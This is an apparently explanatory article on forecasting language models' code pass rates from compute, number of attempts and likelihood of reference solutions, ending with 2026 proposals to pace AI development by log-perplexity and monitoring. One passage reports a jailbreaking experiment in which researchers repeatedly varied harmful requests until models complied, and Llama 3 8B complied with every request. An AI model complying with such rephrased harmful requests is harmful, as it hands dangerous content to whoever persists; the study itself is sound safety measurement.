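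Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model but change which answers it finishes. They pause generation at intervals, copy the partial answers that look promising, and drop some of the others. They weight the answers so that the total probability stays the same. For example, if 5 of 100 half-written programs look promising, each starts with a weight of 0.01. The evaluator might replace these five with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.001. If one of the 50 passes, it adds 0.001 to the estimated pass rate.

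Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate of p is unbiased even if the evaluator is bad at spotting promising answers, although the method then saves little or no work. The estimate can still be zero, so the earlier problem with taking its logarithm remains. They used the model's internal activity to identify promising answers and tested the method on safety tasks, such as estimating how often a model writes a toxic story. They didn't test it on code, where a program can look promising until its last line and still fail.

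## Later tests of the power law: training compute and number of attempts

Several groups have since fitted power laws to the negative logarithm of the pass rate, using their own models. Some related it to training compute (C), as OpenAI did, and others to the number of attempts (k). Most averaged the pass rates over a benchmark and then took the logarithm, whereas OpenAI took the logarithms first. They therefore tested a similar formula, and their results don't directly confirm or refute OpenAI's.

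### Many attempts at one problem

On a single problem with pass rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. When that chance is small, −ln(pass@k) is close to (1 − p)^k, because −ln(1 − x) ≈ x for small x.

At a pass rate of 5%, the chance that every attempt fails is 7.7% after 50 attempts, 0.6% after 100 and 0.004% after 200. Every 50 extra attempts divide it by 13. This decline is exponential, so it eventually outpaces any power law. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of attempts would divide the chance of failure by the same factor.

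Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found a slower decline when they averaged over whole benchmarks. They had Llama 3 models make 10,000 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and in three sets of maths problems. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which the fix changes only one file. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a much weaker model, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

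Brown and colleagues borrowed the formula from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, put k in place of C, and applied it to the benchmark average:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ A·k^(−b).

The formula described most of the curves fairly well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a clear exception on MiniF2F, where the model has to write proofs that a computer can check. The formula was also no use for Pythia, a family of open research models, on CodeContests, because all eight Pythia models failed all 10,000 attempts at every problem.

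### Why the average follows a power law

The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over problems can follow a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the power law to a small share of very hard problems.

For example, suppose half of a benchmark's problems have a pass rate of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. The table shows the expected share of problems still unsolved after k attempts.

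| Attempts (k) | Problems with p = 10% | Problems with p = 1% | Problems with p = 0.1% | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 8% |

The model solves nearly all of a group once k is well above 1/p. By then most of the remaining failures come from harder problems, which are fewer but almost all still unsolved. The total therefore halves with each tenfold increase in k, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.30. If every problem had a pass rate of 1%, the last column would match the third, and failures would almost vanish by 1,000 attempts.

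Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues prove that if the density of problems with pass rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, then −ln(pass@k) falls in proportion to k^(−b) when k is large. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in k implies a density of this form. A smaller b means a larger share of very hard problems. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1, and the average chance of failing all k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1).

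They checked this against Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Failure on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, the average across problems followed a power law, and the pass rates were concentrated near zero as predicted.

The theory also explains an exception from a separate jailbreaking experiment, in which other researchers repeatedly varied harmful requests until an AI model complied. The average followed a power law for most models, but failures disappeared faster for Llama 3 8B. Every request succeeded within the sampling budget for that model, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the two cases, with average failure falling faster than any power of k if the density of problems vanishes quickly enough near p =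 0.

The exponent b therefore depends partly on the benchmark. Removing the hardest 5% of the problems would change b even though the model stayed the same. A real benchmark also has a finite number of problems, so the power law must stop holding at some k. Once k is far above 1/p for the hardest problem, the average falls exponentially too, or levels off if some problems are impossible.

### Forecasts for larger numbers of attempts

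Based on the theory, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues forecast pass@k by fitting a curve to the distribution of pass rates across problems and calculating pass@k from that curve, instead of extending a line through the measured values. On simulated data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the error of extending the line, or the same error with 100 to 10,000 times less sampling.

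The improvement depends on choosing a suitable curve. Singh and Singh construct two benchmarks that nobody could distinguish using 64 attempts per problem, because the number of passes has the same distribution in both. Pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first benchmark and take only a limited set of values in the second. As the number of attempts k grows, average failure eventually falls as 1/(k + 1) in the first and exponentially in the second.

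Kazdan and colleagues predicted pass@k for k up to 10,000, but they say AI companies need predictions for k several orders of magnitude larger. They couldn't measure pass rates below 1 in 10,000 with their data, so they couldn't check how well their method handles the problems that matter most at that scale.

Training after the initial run can change the whole curve, so a power law in k that describes a model before reinforcement learning can't be relied on afterwards. In reinforcement learning for code, the model attempts problems and training reinforces the programs that pass the tests. Decugis and colleagues found that a standard version of this raised pass@1 on CodeContests but lowered pass@k for large k, because the model's attempts became less varied. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the gain shrank as the token budget grew. Reinforcement learning raised the solve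 rate from 6% to 18% with 1,000 tokens per problem, but only from 39% to 44% with 500,000.

### Apple's test on HumanEval

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran the most direct later test of whether compute predicts coding performance. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. The training data was about 75% web text, 15% code and 10% worked mathematics. Their 12 benchmarks included HumanEval and LBPP, a set of harder Python problems.

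For the main test, they kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 20 and fitted −ln Q = A·C^(−b), where Q is the benchmark pass rate. They used models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations to predict models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. For comparison, they fitted a "broken" scaling law, a curve with a bend and six adjustable constants instead of two. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with the error relative to the true score in brackets.

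| Benchmark | Power law | Broken scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.7 (5.1%) | 2.9 (8.3%) |
| LBPP | 1.5 (13.4%) | 0.7 (6.7%) |
| Average of all 12 | 2.0 (4.7%) | 2.5 (5.0%) |

The power law did better on HumanEval and worse on LBPP, so these results don't settle which shape is right for code. The absolute and relative errors imply that the large models solved about a third of HumanEval and 11% of LBPP. A 1.5-point error is small in absolute terms but more than an eighth of the LBPP score.

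The extrapolation was also much shorter than OpenAI's, which covered at least a factor of 1,000. Before fitting the power law, Krajewski and colleagues removed every result less than five percentage points above chance, because low scores were noisy. Chance is practically zero on HumanEval, so this excludes pass rates below about 5%. The test therefore leaves out rare successes, which are the main reason for using log pass rates. Taking the logarithm of the average doesn't recover information about them, because the hardest problems contribute so little to Q.

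When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models on C4, a collection of web pages, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance level, even with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, while general question answering still improved as expected. The constants A and b therefore apply to a particular mixture of training data, and a developer who adds more code to the mixture for the final model can't just extend the line fitted to earlier models.

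### Compute and attempts together

Krajewski and colleagues also measured pass@k on HumanEval for different amounts of training compute. On a log-log plot, −ln(pass@k) was close to a straight line in k, and the line was steeper for models with more compute. They combined the two trends in one formula. With Q now standing for pass@k, it is

ln(−ln Q) = ln A − b·ln C − g·ln k − h·ln C·ln k,

where g and h are two more fitted constants. The slope against ln k is −(g + h·ln C), so a positive h makes extra attempts more valuable for models with more compute. They fitted the formula to models below 6 × 10^21 operations with up to 32 attempts. On held-out results outside that range, it was wrong by 2.8 percentage points on average, or 7.9% of the score.

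The formula can't hold for very weak models. When C is small enough, g + h·ln C becomes negative, which would mean that extra attempts reduce the chance of success.

Part of the steepening is arithmetic, because a weak model's line has to be shallow. Doubling the number of attempts can at most double pass@k, so it can lower −ln(pass@k) by at most ln 2, or 0.69. For a model that solves 0.02% of problems, −ln(pass@k) is 8.5, so the fall is at most 8%. For a model that solves 30%, −ln(pass@k) is 1.2, and doubling the attempts can raise pass@k to at most 1 − 0.7² = 51%, so the fall can be as large as 44%.

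Brown and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and found that curves for models in the same family had similar shapes but were shifted sideways, so a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same score. This is compatible with the steepening, since the stronger model may be further along the same curve, at a point where −ln(pass@k) falls faster.

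Training may also remove hard problems from the tail. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which some inputs are inherently less predictable than others. As the number of training examples grows, the exponent of k rises until it reaches a limit set by the inherently hard inputs. Levi concludes that developers should use compute for training until the exponent levels off, and then for more attempts. Results from simulations, an image-labelling dataset and a mathematics task supported the prediction, but Levi didn't test it on code.

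Roberts and colleagues use a formula without any such interaction. They average the logarithms, as OpenAI did, and add a separate term for attempts:

average of −ln(pass@k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. In this formula, a given increase in k lowers the left side by the same amount for every model. A floor also remains however large k becomes, although a model with any chance of solving each problem would eventually solve them all. The formula may still be accurate over a limited range. They fitted it to 106 models and checkpoints with fewer than a billion parameters, on eight simple tasks that didn't include coding.

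### How far ahead the compute law can see

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues measured how close in compute the small models must be to the model whose performance they are used to predict. They used eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and checkpoints saved during their training. The models attempted 128 problems from MATH and 128 from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Neither benchmark involves code, but answers to both are either right or wrong, so they could calculate pass@k in the same way.

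The target was the largest Pythia model at the end of its training, after about 2.16 × 10^22 operations. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted

−ln(pass@k) = E + A·C^(−b)

to checkpoints below a chosen compute limit, predicted the target, and then raised the limit and repeated the process. On GSM8K, predictions for k = 1 and k = 100 became reliable once the fit included checkpoints within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For k = 10,000 the factor was about 30. With only smaller models, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unstable.

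Even the reliable predictions for k = 1 and k = 100 had an error of about 10% in −ln(pass@k). For a model with a true pass rate of 5%, the predicted rate would be between 3.7% and 6.7%.

The constants also changed with the number of attempts. On GSM8K, the exponent b rose from about 0.12 at k = 1 to 0.38 at k = 10,000, while E fell from about 2 to 0. The compute exponent in Krajewski and colleagues' joint formula, b + h·ln k, also depends on k. The trends in pass@1 and pass@100 therefore differ in more than their starting points. Even so, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found that fitting several values of k together generally improved forecasts for k = 1.

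Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues interpret E as a sign of how hard the benchmark is, because on MATH it was still about 0.45 at k = 10,000. Other results make that doubtful. If E is 0.45, pass@10,000 can't exceed 64%, yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 98.4% of Brown and colleagues' MATH problems within 10,000 attempts. On GSM8K, E = 2 implies that pass@1 can't exceed 14%, but Krajewski and colleagues' large models scored about 58%, judging by their reported errors. E seems to reflect the Pythia models, or the limits of the fit, more than the difficulty of the problems.

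### Model size and training tokens

Two models can use the same compute in different ways, because compute is roughly six times the number of parameters, N, multiplied by the number of training tokens, D. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues therefore tried a second formula with separate terms:

−ln(pass@k) = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ.

This fitted the whole set of checkpoints more closely but predicted the largest model no better overall. A third formula, which uses the probability of reference solutions instead, had a similar prediction error.

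They prove that the compute formula follows from the one for size and tokens if the developer always chooses the best N and D for the available compute. The exponent for compute is then βγ/(β + γ), or about 0.13 if β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2. A developer who instead keeps N and D in a fixed ratio multiplies both by √10 for each tenfold increase in compute. The term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates, so the exponent for compute falls towards 0.2/2 = 0.1.

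Forecasts can go wrong if a developer trains the small models with 20 tokens per parameter and the large one with 160, because the points no longer lie on one compute curve. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for size and tokens, without E, to models with different ratios of tokens to parameters. Its average error was 1.8 percentage points on a held-out set that contained their largest training budgets and their highest ratio, 160.

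### Tasks that don't follow a simple law

The most pessimistic survey is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* by Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025). They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

However, their formula predicts a task score from pretraining loss (the log-perplexity of held-out text), not from compute, and it doesn't take the logarithm of a pass rate. They count a steep S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, whereas −ln Q = A·C^(−b) implies an S-shaped rise in Q. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also point out that none of the 46 tasks required the model to generate an open-ended answer such as a program. The 39% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often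 log pass rates on coding problems follow a power law.

Their evidence that trends depend on experimental details is more relevant to code. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, showed a clean trend in one study but a trend that changed direction in another, which used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of loss.

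The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages. A formula based on compute avoids this choice, but it still depends on the training data.

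Another difficulty is that, as models scale up, they can at first get worse at a benchmark's hard questions while improving on its easy ones. Wu and Lo found this pattern on MMLU and, to varying degrees, on five BIG-Bench tasks. A formula in which the pass rate can only rise will not fit the hard questions.

Their solution resembles OpenAI's difficulty buckets. They sort the questions into three groups by difficulty, fit separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, and average the two forecasts. Using only models from before the sharp improvement, they predicted the later rise on MMLU, arithmetic and a set of questions in Persian better than a single S-shaped curve did. But they used the full results to find where the rise began, and they chose flexible curves because they already knew the pattern, neither of which a forecaster could do in advance.

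### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions, and the easier ones had better answers.

| Study | Quantity | Predicted from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | Mean log pass rate | Compute | Forecast at least 1,000-fold ahead; one group of HumanEval problems shown |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Log of average pass rate | Compute | Forecasts up to 6.7-fold ahead on 12 benchmarks |
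| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | Log of average pass@k | Compute, or size and tokens | Forecasts useful up to about 100-fold ahead on GSM8K |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | Task scores | Loss | Smooth fit on 18 of 46 tasks |

The choice of tasks accounts for some of the disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks on which their models made clear progress, and dropped scores too close to chance. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and any problem that one of its models never solved. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted every task in the earlier study, including those on which small models had shown little sign of learning.

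Predictions also depend on how well the small models are tuned. In a later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate.

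Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer gives every model the same small amount of tuning, the smallest models will tend to end up furthest above their best possible loss. The fitted line is then too steep, which makes the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

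Differences in training may help explain why OpenAI could extrapolate further than the Pythia study. OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different sizes. The Pythia study used checkpoints from unfinished runs, before the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, had reached its final low value. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the squared error of their loss predictions by 98%. They measured loss rather than pass rates, so the size of the effect on code is unknown.

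Better tuning doesn't remove the problem entirely. Lourie, Cho and colleagues still found that small errors compound during extrapolation. They recommend using small models to understand how a design behaves as it grows, and relying less on exact predictions.

### A forecaster without a fixed formula

A neural network can instead learn the shape of scaling curves from data. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, NeuNeu, on the results of 144 published training runs. The runs covered six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 training datasets. With 66 tasks per run, this gave 9,504 curves.

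NeuNeu makes its forecast from a model's task scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. Ordinary scaling laws reduce those probabilities to a single average loss. Two models can have the same average loss but differ in which tokens they predict poorly, and NeuNeu can use that difference.

After seeing the first 20% of a new training run, NeuNeu predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 points for S-shaped curves based on loss, even though those curves used the true future loss. NeuNeu also did better than the fixed formulas on model families it had not seen in training. Its forecasts came with ranges meant to contain 80% of the results, and they contained 77.6%. Krajewski and colleagues gave no such ranges.

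NeuNeu can't replace a forecast like OpenAI's, because it needs results from the run it is predicting. A developer would have to use a fifth of the run's compute before making the forecast. Hu, Pan and colleagues give separate results only for tests of knowledge and common sense, such as ARC and MMLU, so these results don't show whether the method works for coding. If a model had not yet solved any problems on a coding benchmark, its past scores would all be zero, and NeuNeu would have to rely on the token probabilities alone.

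## Scoring the likelihood of correct code

A model that fails every problem on a benchmark still assigns some probability to every correct program. Researchers can give the model a reference solution and calculate how likely it was to write that exact program. This works even for models too weak to produce a correct solution in any practical number of samples. But the result is not a pass rate and is difficult to convert into one.

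### One pass through a reference solution

The evaluator feeds the model the problem's prompt followed by the reference solution. At each position in the solution, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator records the probability of the token that the solution contains there. The product of the recorded probabilities is the probability that the model, sampling at temperature 1, would write exactly this program.

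Suppose a solution has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.09, so the negative log-probability is 2.41, and dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 0.60. For longer programs, evaluators add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because the product can round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. For example, a 2,000-token program with a log-perplexity of 0.5 has a probability of about 10^(−434).

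The calculation is fast because the evaluator already has the whole program, so the model can process all the tokens in parallel instead of generating them one at a time. The evaluator also doesn't have to run any tests. HumanEval needs only 164 forward passes, one for each reference solution, whereas measuring pass rates of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% would require generating 16 million programs. Repeating the calculation gives the same answer, so there is no random error from sampling programs, although 164 reference solutions are still a small sample of the code that might matter.

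The measure is also smooth. In the earlier example of a program that depends on one comparison, the greedy score jumped from 0 to 1 between the second and third of four models. The negative log-probability falls with each model, from 2.30 to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.11. It is always finite because a language model gives every token a probability above zero. This is why Hu and colleagues used reference solutions instead when a problem had too few passes to fit a curve.

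### Bits per byte

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and different models use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens. If two models give a 120-character program the same probability, but one tokenizer splits it into 40 tokens and the other into 30, the model with 40 tokens will have the lower log-perplexity.

| | First tokenizer | Second tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 30 |
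| Total negative log-probability | 24 | 24 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The second model's log-perplexity is a third higher, although the two models predict the program equally well. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = total negative log-probability / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to base 2, and an ordinary character of code takes one byte. The result also measures compression. The program above normally takes 960 bits, but a compressor built on either model could store it in about 35 bits.

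### Many correct programs, one reference

At temperature 1, the pass rate is the sum of the probabilities the model assigns to all the programs that pass. The probability of a single reference solution that passes therefore can't exceed the pass rate. It can be far lower, and the gap can differ between models.

Suppose one model spreads 60% of its probability evenly over 600 correct programs, one of which is the reference solution. Another model puts 20% on the reference solution and the other 80% on wrong programs. The second model is 200 times as likely to write the reference solution, but its pass rate is a third of the first model's.

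Style causes a similar problem. A reference solution might contain ten tokens that are variable names and comments, and one that determines whether the program works. If a model's probability for each of the ten rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the total negative log-probability falls by 9.2. If its probability for the one that matters rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the total falls by only 1.6. Yet only the second change makes the model more likely to write a working program, by a factor of five. A model trained on more code by the people who wrote the reference solutions could easily improve in the first way.

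A bigger limitation for current models is that the likelihood leaves out the effect of reasoning. Many models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reference solution usually contains only the finished program, so its likelihood measures how likely the model is to write that program without reasoning first. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time without reasoning and 60% of the time with it, the likelihood reflects only the 5%. An evaluator could let the model reason before scoring the reference solution, but would have to repeat this for many samples of reasoning, which would use up much of the compute that scoring saves.

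### When the less accurate model has the better score

Log-perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that chooses between two options and always gives its choice the same probability, 1 − γ. If it is right a fraction a of the time, then

log-perplexity = −a·ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a)·ln γ.

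| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.47 |

Choosing between these two models by log-perplexity would mean picking the less accurate one. Each of the second model's wrong answers has a loss of 4.6, and these losses make up nearly all of its score. At 99% confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 91% to match the first model's score.

Veličković and colleagues also show that averaging over a long text can hide a fatal mistake. They studied models copying strings of zeros and ones. They prove that if a model of a common type can confidently copy arbitrarily long strings of one kind, it must copy some other long strings wrongly with almost the same log-perplexity. A small model they trained on the task and Google's Gemma 3 4B both tended to fail this way when a long row of zeros ended in a one, although Gemma's results were noisier.

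The same thing can happen with code. If a model gives a probability of 0.001 to one essential token in a 1,000-token program, it will almost never write the program correctly. Yet that token adds only 0.007 to the average negative log-probability (the log-perplexity), compared with 6.9 to the total. Totals are therefore a better guide than averages to whether a model can produce a whole program, although they still include all the tokens that don't matter to correctness.

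### Forecasting in two stages

To predict a benchmark score from likelihood, a developer fits two curves. The first predicts log-perplexity from training compute, and the second converts log-perplexity into a score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main approaches in earlier work. Some researchers used the model's loss on general text as the intermediate measure, and others used its loss on the task's answers.

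This approach is attractive because the first curve can include models far too small to pass any test. The second curve connects log-perplexity with actual scores, so the developer can fit it only to models that sometimes succeed, and then has to extend it to a log-perplexity that none of them has reached.

The main objection is that errors compound. Suppose a developer has two small models with log-perplexities of 0.50 and 0.40 on the reference solutions and measured pass rates of 2% and 10%. The developer predicts a log-perplexity of 0.30 for the planned model and extends a straight line on the log-odds scale to forecast a pass rate of 38%. The table shows how the forecast changes if the predicted log-perplexity is off by 0.02 or the larger model's measured pass rate is off by two percentage points.

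| Planned model's log-perplexity | Larger model's pass rate: 8% | 10% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 22% | 30% | 38% |
| 0.30 | 27% | 38% | 48% |
| 0.28 | 33% | 46% | 57% |

Either error alone moves the forecast by 8 to 11 points, and together they can move it by almost 20. Krajewski and colleagues found that direct fits to compute did better for this reason. Still, when a two-stage forecast fails, the developer can see which stage was wrong.

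### Same loss, different ability

The second stage also assumes that two models with the same loss have the same ability. Du and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, the 2024 paper that found a tipping point on MMLU. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text, keeping the corpus, tokenizer and model design fixed, and found that models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks.

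On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size. If they are right, a developer whose small models are all above the threshold has no scores better than guessing to fit the second curve to. Even if the first curve accurately predicts the planned model's loss, the developer won't know whether that loss is low enough for performance to improve. Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty with the likelihood of correct answers.

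The assumption holds less well when the training method changes. Patel and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on downstream tasks. They also ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, by loss on ordinary web text and by performance on six difficult benchmarks. The average correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.36. On USACO, a set of programming olympiad problems and the only coding benchmark of the six, it was 0.25.

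### The reference-solution law

Likelihood on the benchmark's own solutions should be more informative than loss on web text. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tested this alongside their compute law in September 2025, using the same Pythia models and the same two mathematics benchmarks. For each model, they averaged the probabilities of the worked answers supplied with the problems. If G is the negative logarithm of that average, their formula is

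−ln(pass@k) = E + A·G^b,

with separate constants for each k. The exponent is positive here because G is larger for weaker models.

On GSM8K, the law based on reference solutions fitted the results more closely than the law based on compute, and its constants were much more stable. The compute law's constants stabilized only once the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute. The reference-solution law gave nearly the same constants when the researchers fitted it only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target.

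Stable constants didn't lead to much better predictions. The prediction error for the largest model was slightly lower than with the other laws when k was small, and slightly higher when k was large. The stability was also specific to GSM8K. On MATH, the exponent was stable over a factor of only about 100, compared with about 1,000 for the compute law's exponent.

The law is also limited in practice because G is a property of the model whose score the developer wants to predict. Before training that model, the developer would have to forecast G from compute, and any error in that forecast would carry over into the predicted score. The law is more useful after training, when one pass over the reference solutions can replace many thousands of samples.

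The formula averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so G depends almost entirely on the most likely answers, just as −ln Q depends mostly on the easier problems.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues say it isn't obvious why the law works, since a problem probably has exponentially many valid solutions and the benchmark provides only one. They also ask whether the relationship would hold if developers trained models specifically to raise this likelihood. The variety of correct answers may be a greater problem for code than for school mathematics.

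### Choosing which tokens count

Many tokens in a solution don't affect whether it is correct, so one remedy is to give more weight to the ones that do. Patel and colleagues take solutions with written-out reasoning from three strong open models and run them through the model they want to assess. They calculate ten statistics at each token, such as whether the token is among the model's five most probable, and average each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model is uncertain. This gives 80 proxy metrics from a single pass.

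The researchers trained a simple ranking method to combine the 80 metrics, using actual scores on four of the six benchmarks and a random 60% of the models. The average rank correlation was 0.81 on the two held-out benchmarks and 0.78 on USACO. An earlier method, which weights the likelihood of an expert's reasoning by the expert model's own token probabilities, reached only 0.33 overall and 0.39 on USACO. This suggests that adding reasoning to the reference text isn't enough without well-chosen tokens and statistics. When the researchers allowed only one metric, the most frequent choice was how often the model's top prediction matched the expert on rare tokens, which fits the idea that the common tokens are mostly routine.

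These correlations show which model is better, but a forecaster needs to know how many problems a model will solve. In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues fitted the relationship between a proxy metric and accuracy on checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, then used it to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for loss on web text and 5.5 for compute. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten tasks, and none of the tasks involved writing code. The researchers found that proxy metrics followed a smooth power law on USACO during OLMo's training, but they didn't use this to predict the model's USACO score.

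### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

In November 2026, log-perplexity on code became the basis of a proposal for limiting AI development. Jakub Pachocki argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that log-perplexity is the best single measure of progress in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmarks that suited GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4, but OpenAI can measure every model's log-perplexity on the same data. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, that data is a fixed snapshot of company code kept out of training. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on its own codebase in 2023.

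GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems at that point. A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 37% to 47%, which makes a 100-token passage of the code about ten billion times more probable.

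These numbers are hard to compare with results from other datasets. Lower is better, but the largest Codex model's 2021 log-perplexity of about 0.50 isn't directly comparable with 0.76 because it was measured on different code with a different tokenizer.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date.

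Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress after pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, since some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

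A drop in loss is hard to interpret when the floor is unknown. If the floor is 0.4, going from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 10% of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.6, the same drop removes 20%. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, even as each small drop brings a larger increase in intelligence.

### Tokenizers and a small test set

Microsoft soon published a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, explaining that the comparison was possible because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte, on different datasets. Sharing the test data more widely would also make it harder to keep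 out of training.

Even OpenAI's own series may not be fully consistent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published graph doesn't correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. The nearly flat stretch after GPT-4 could then hide some progress.

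The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph, including its steep fall in 2026, might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small set from one company can overstate general progress if newer training data happens to contain more code like it. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automated research.

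### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

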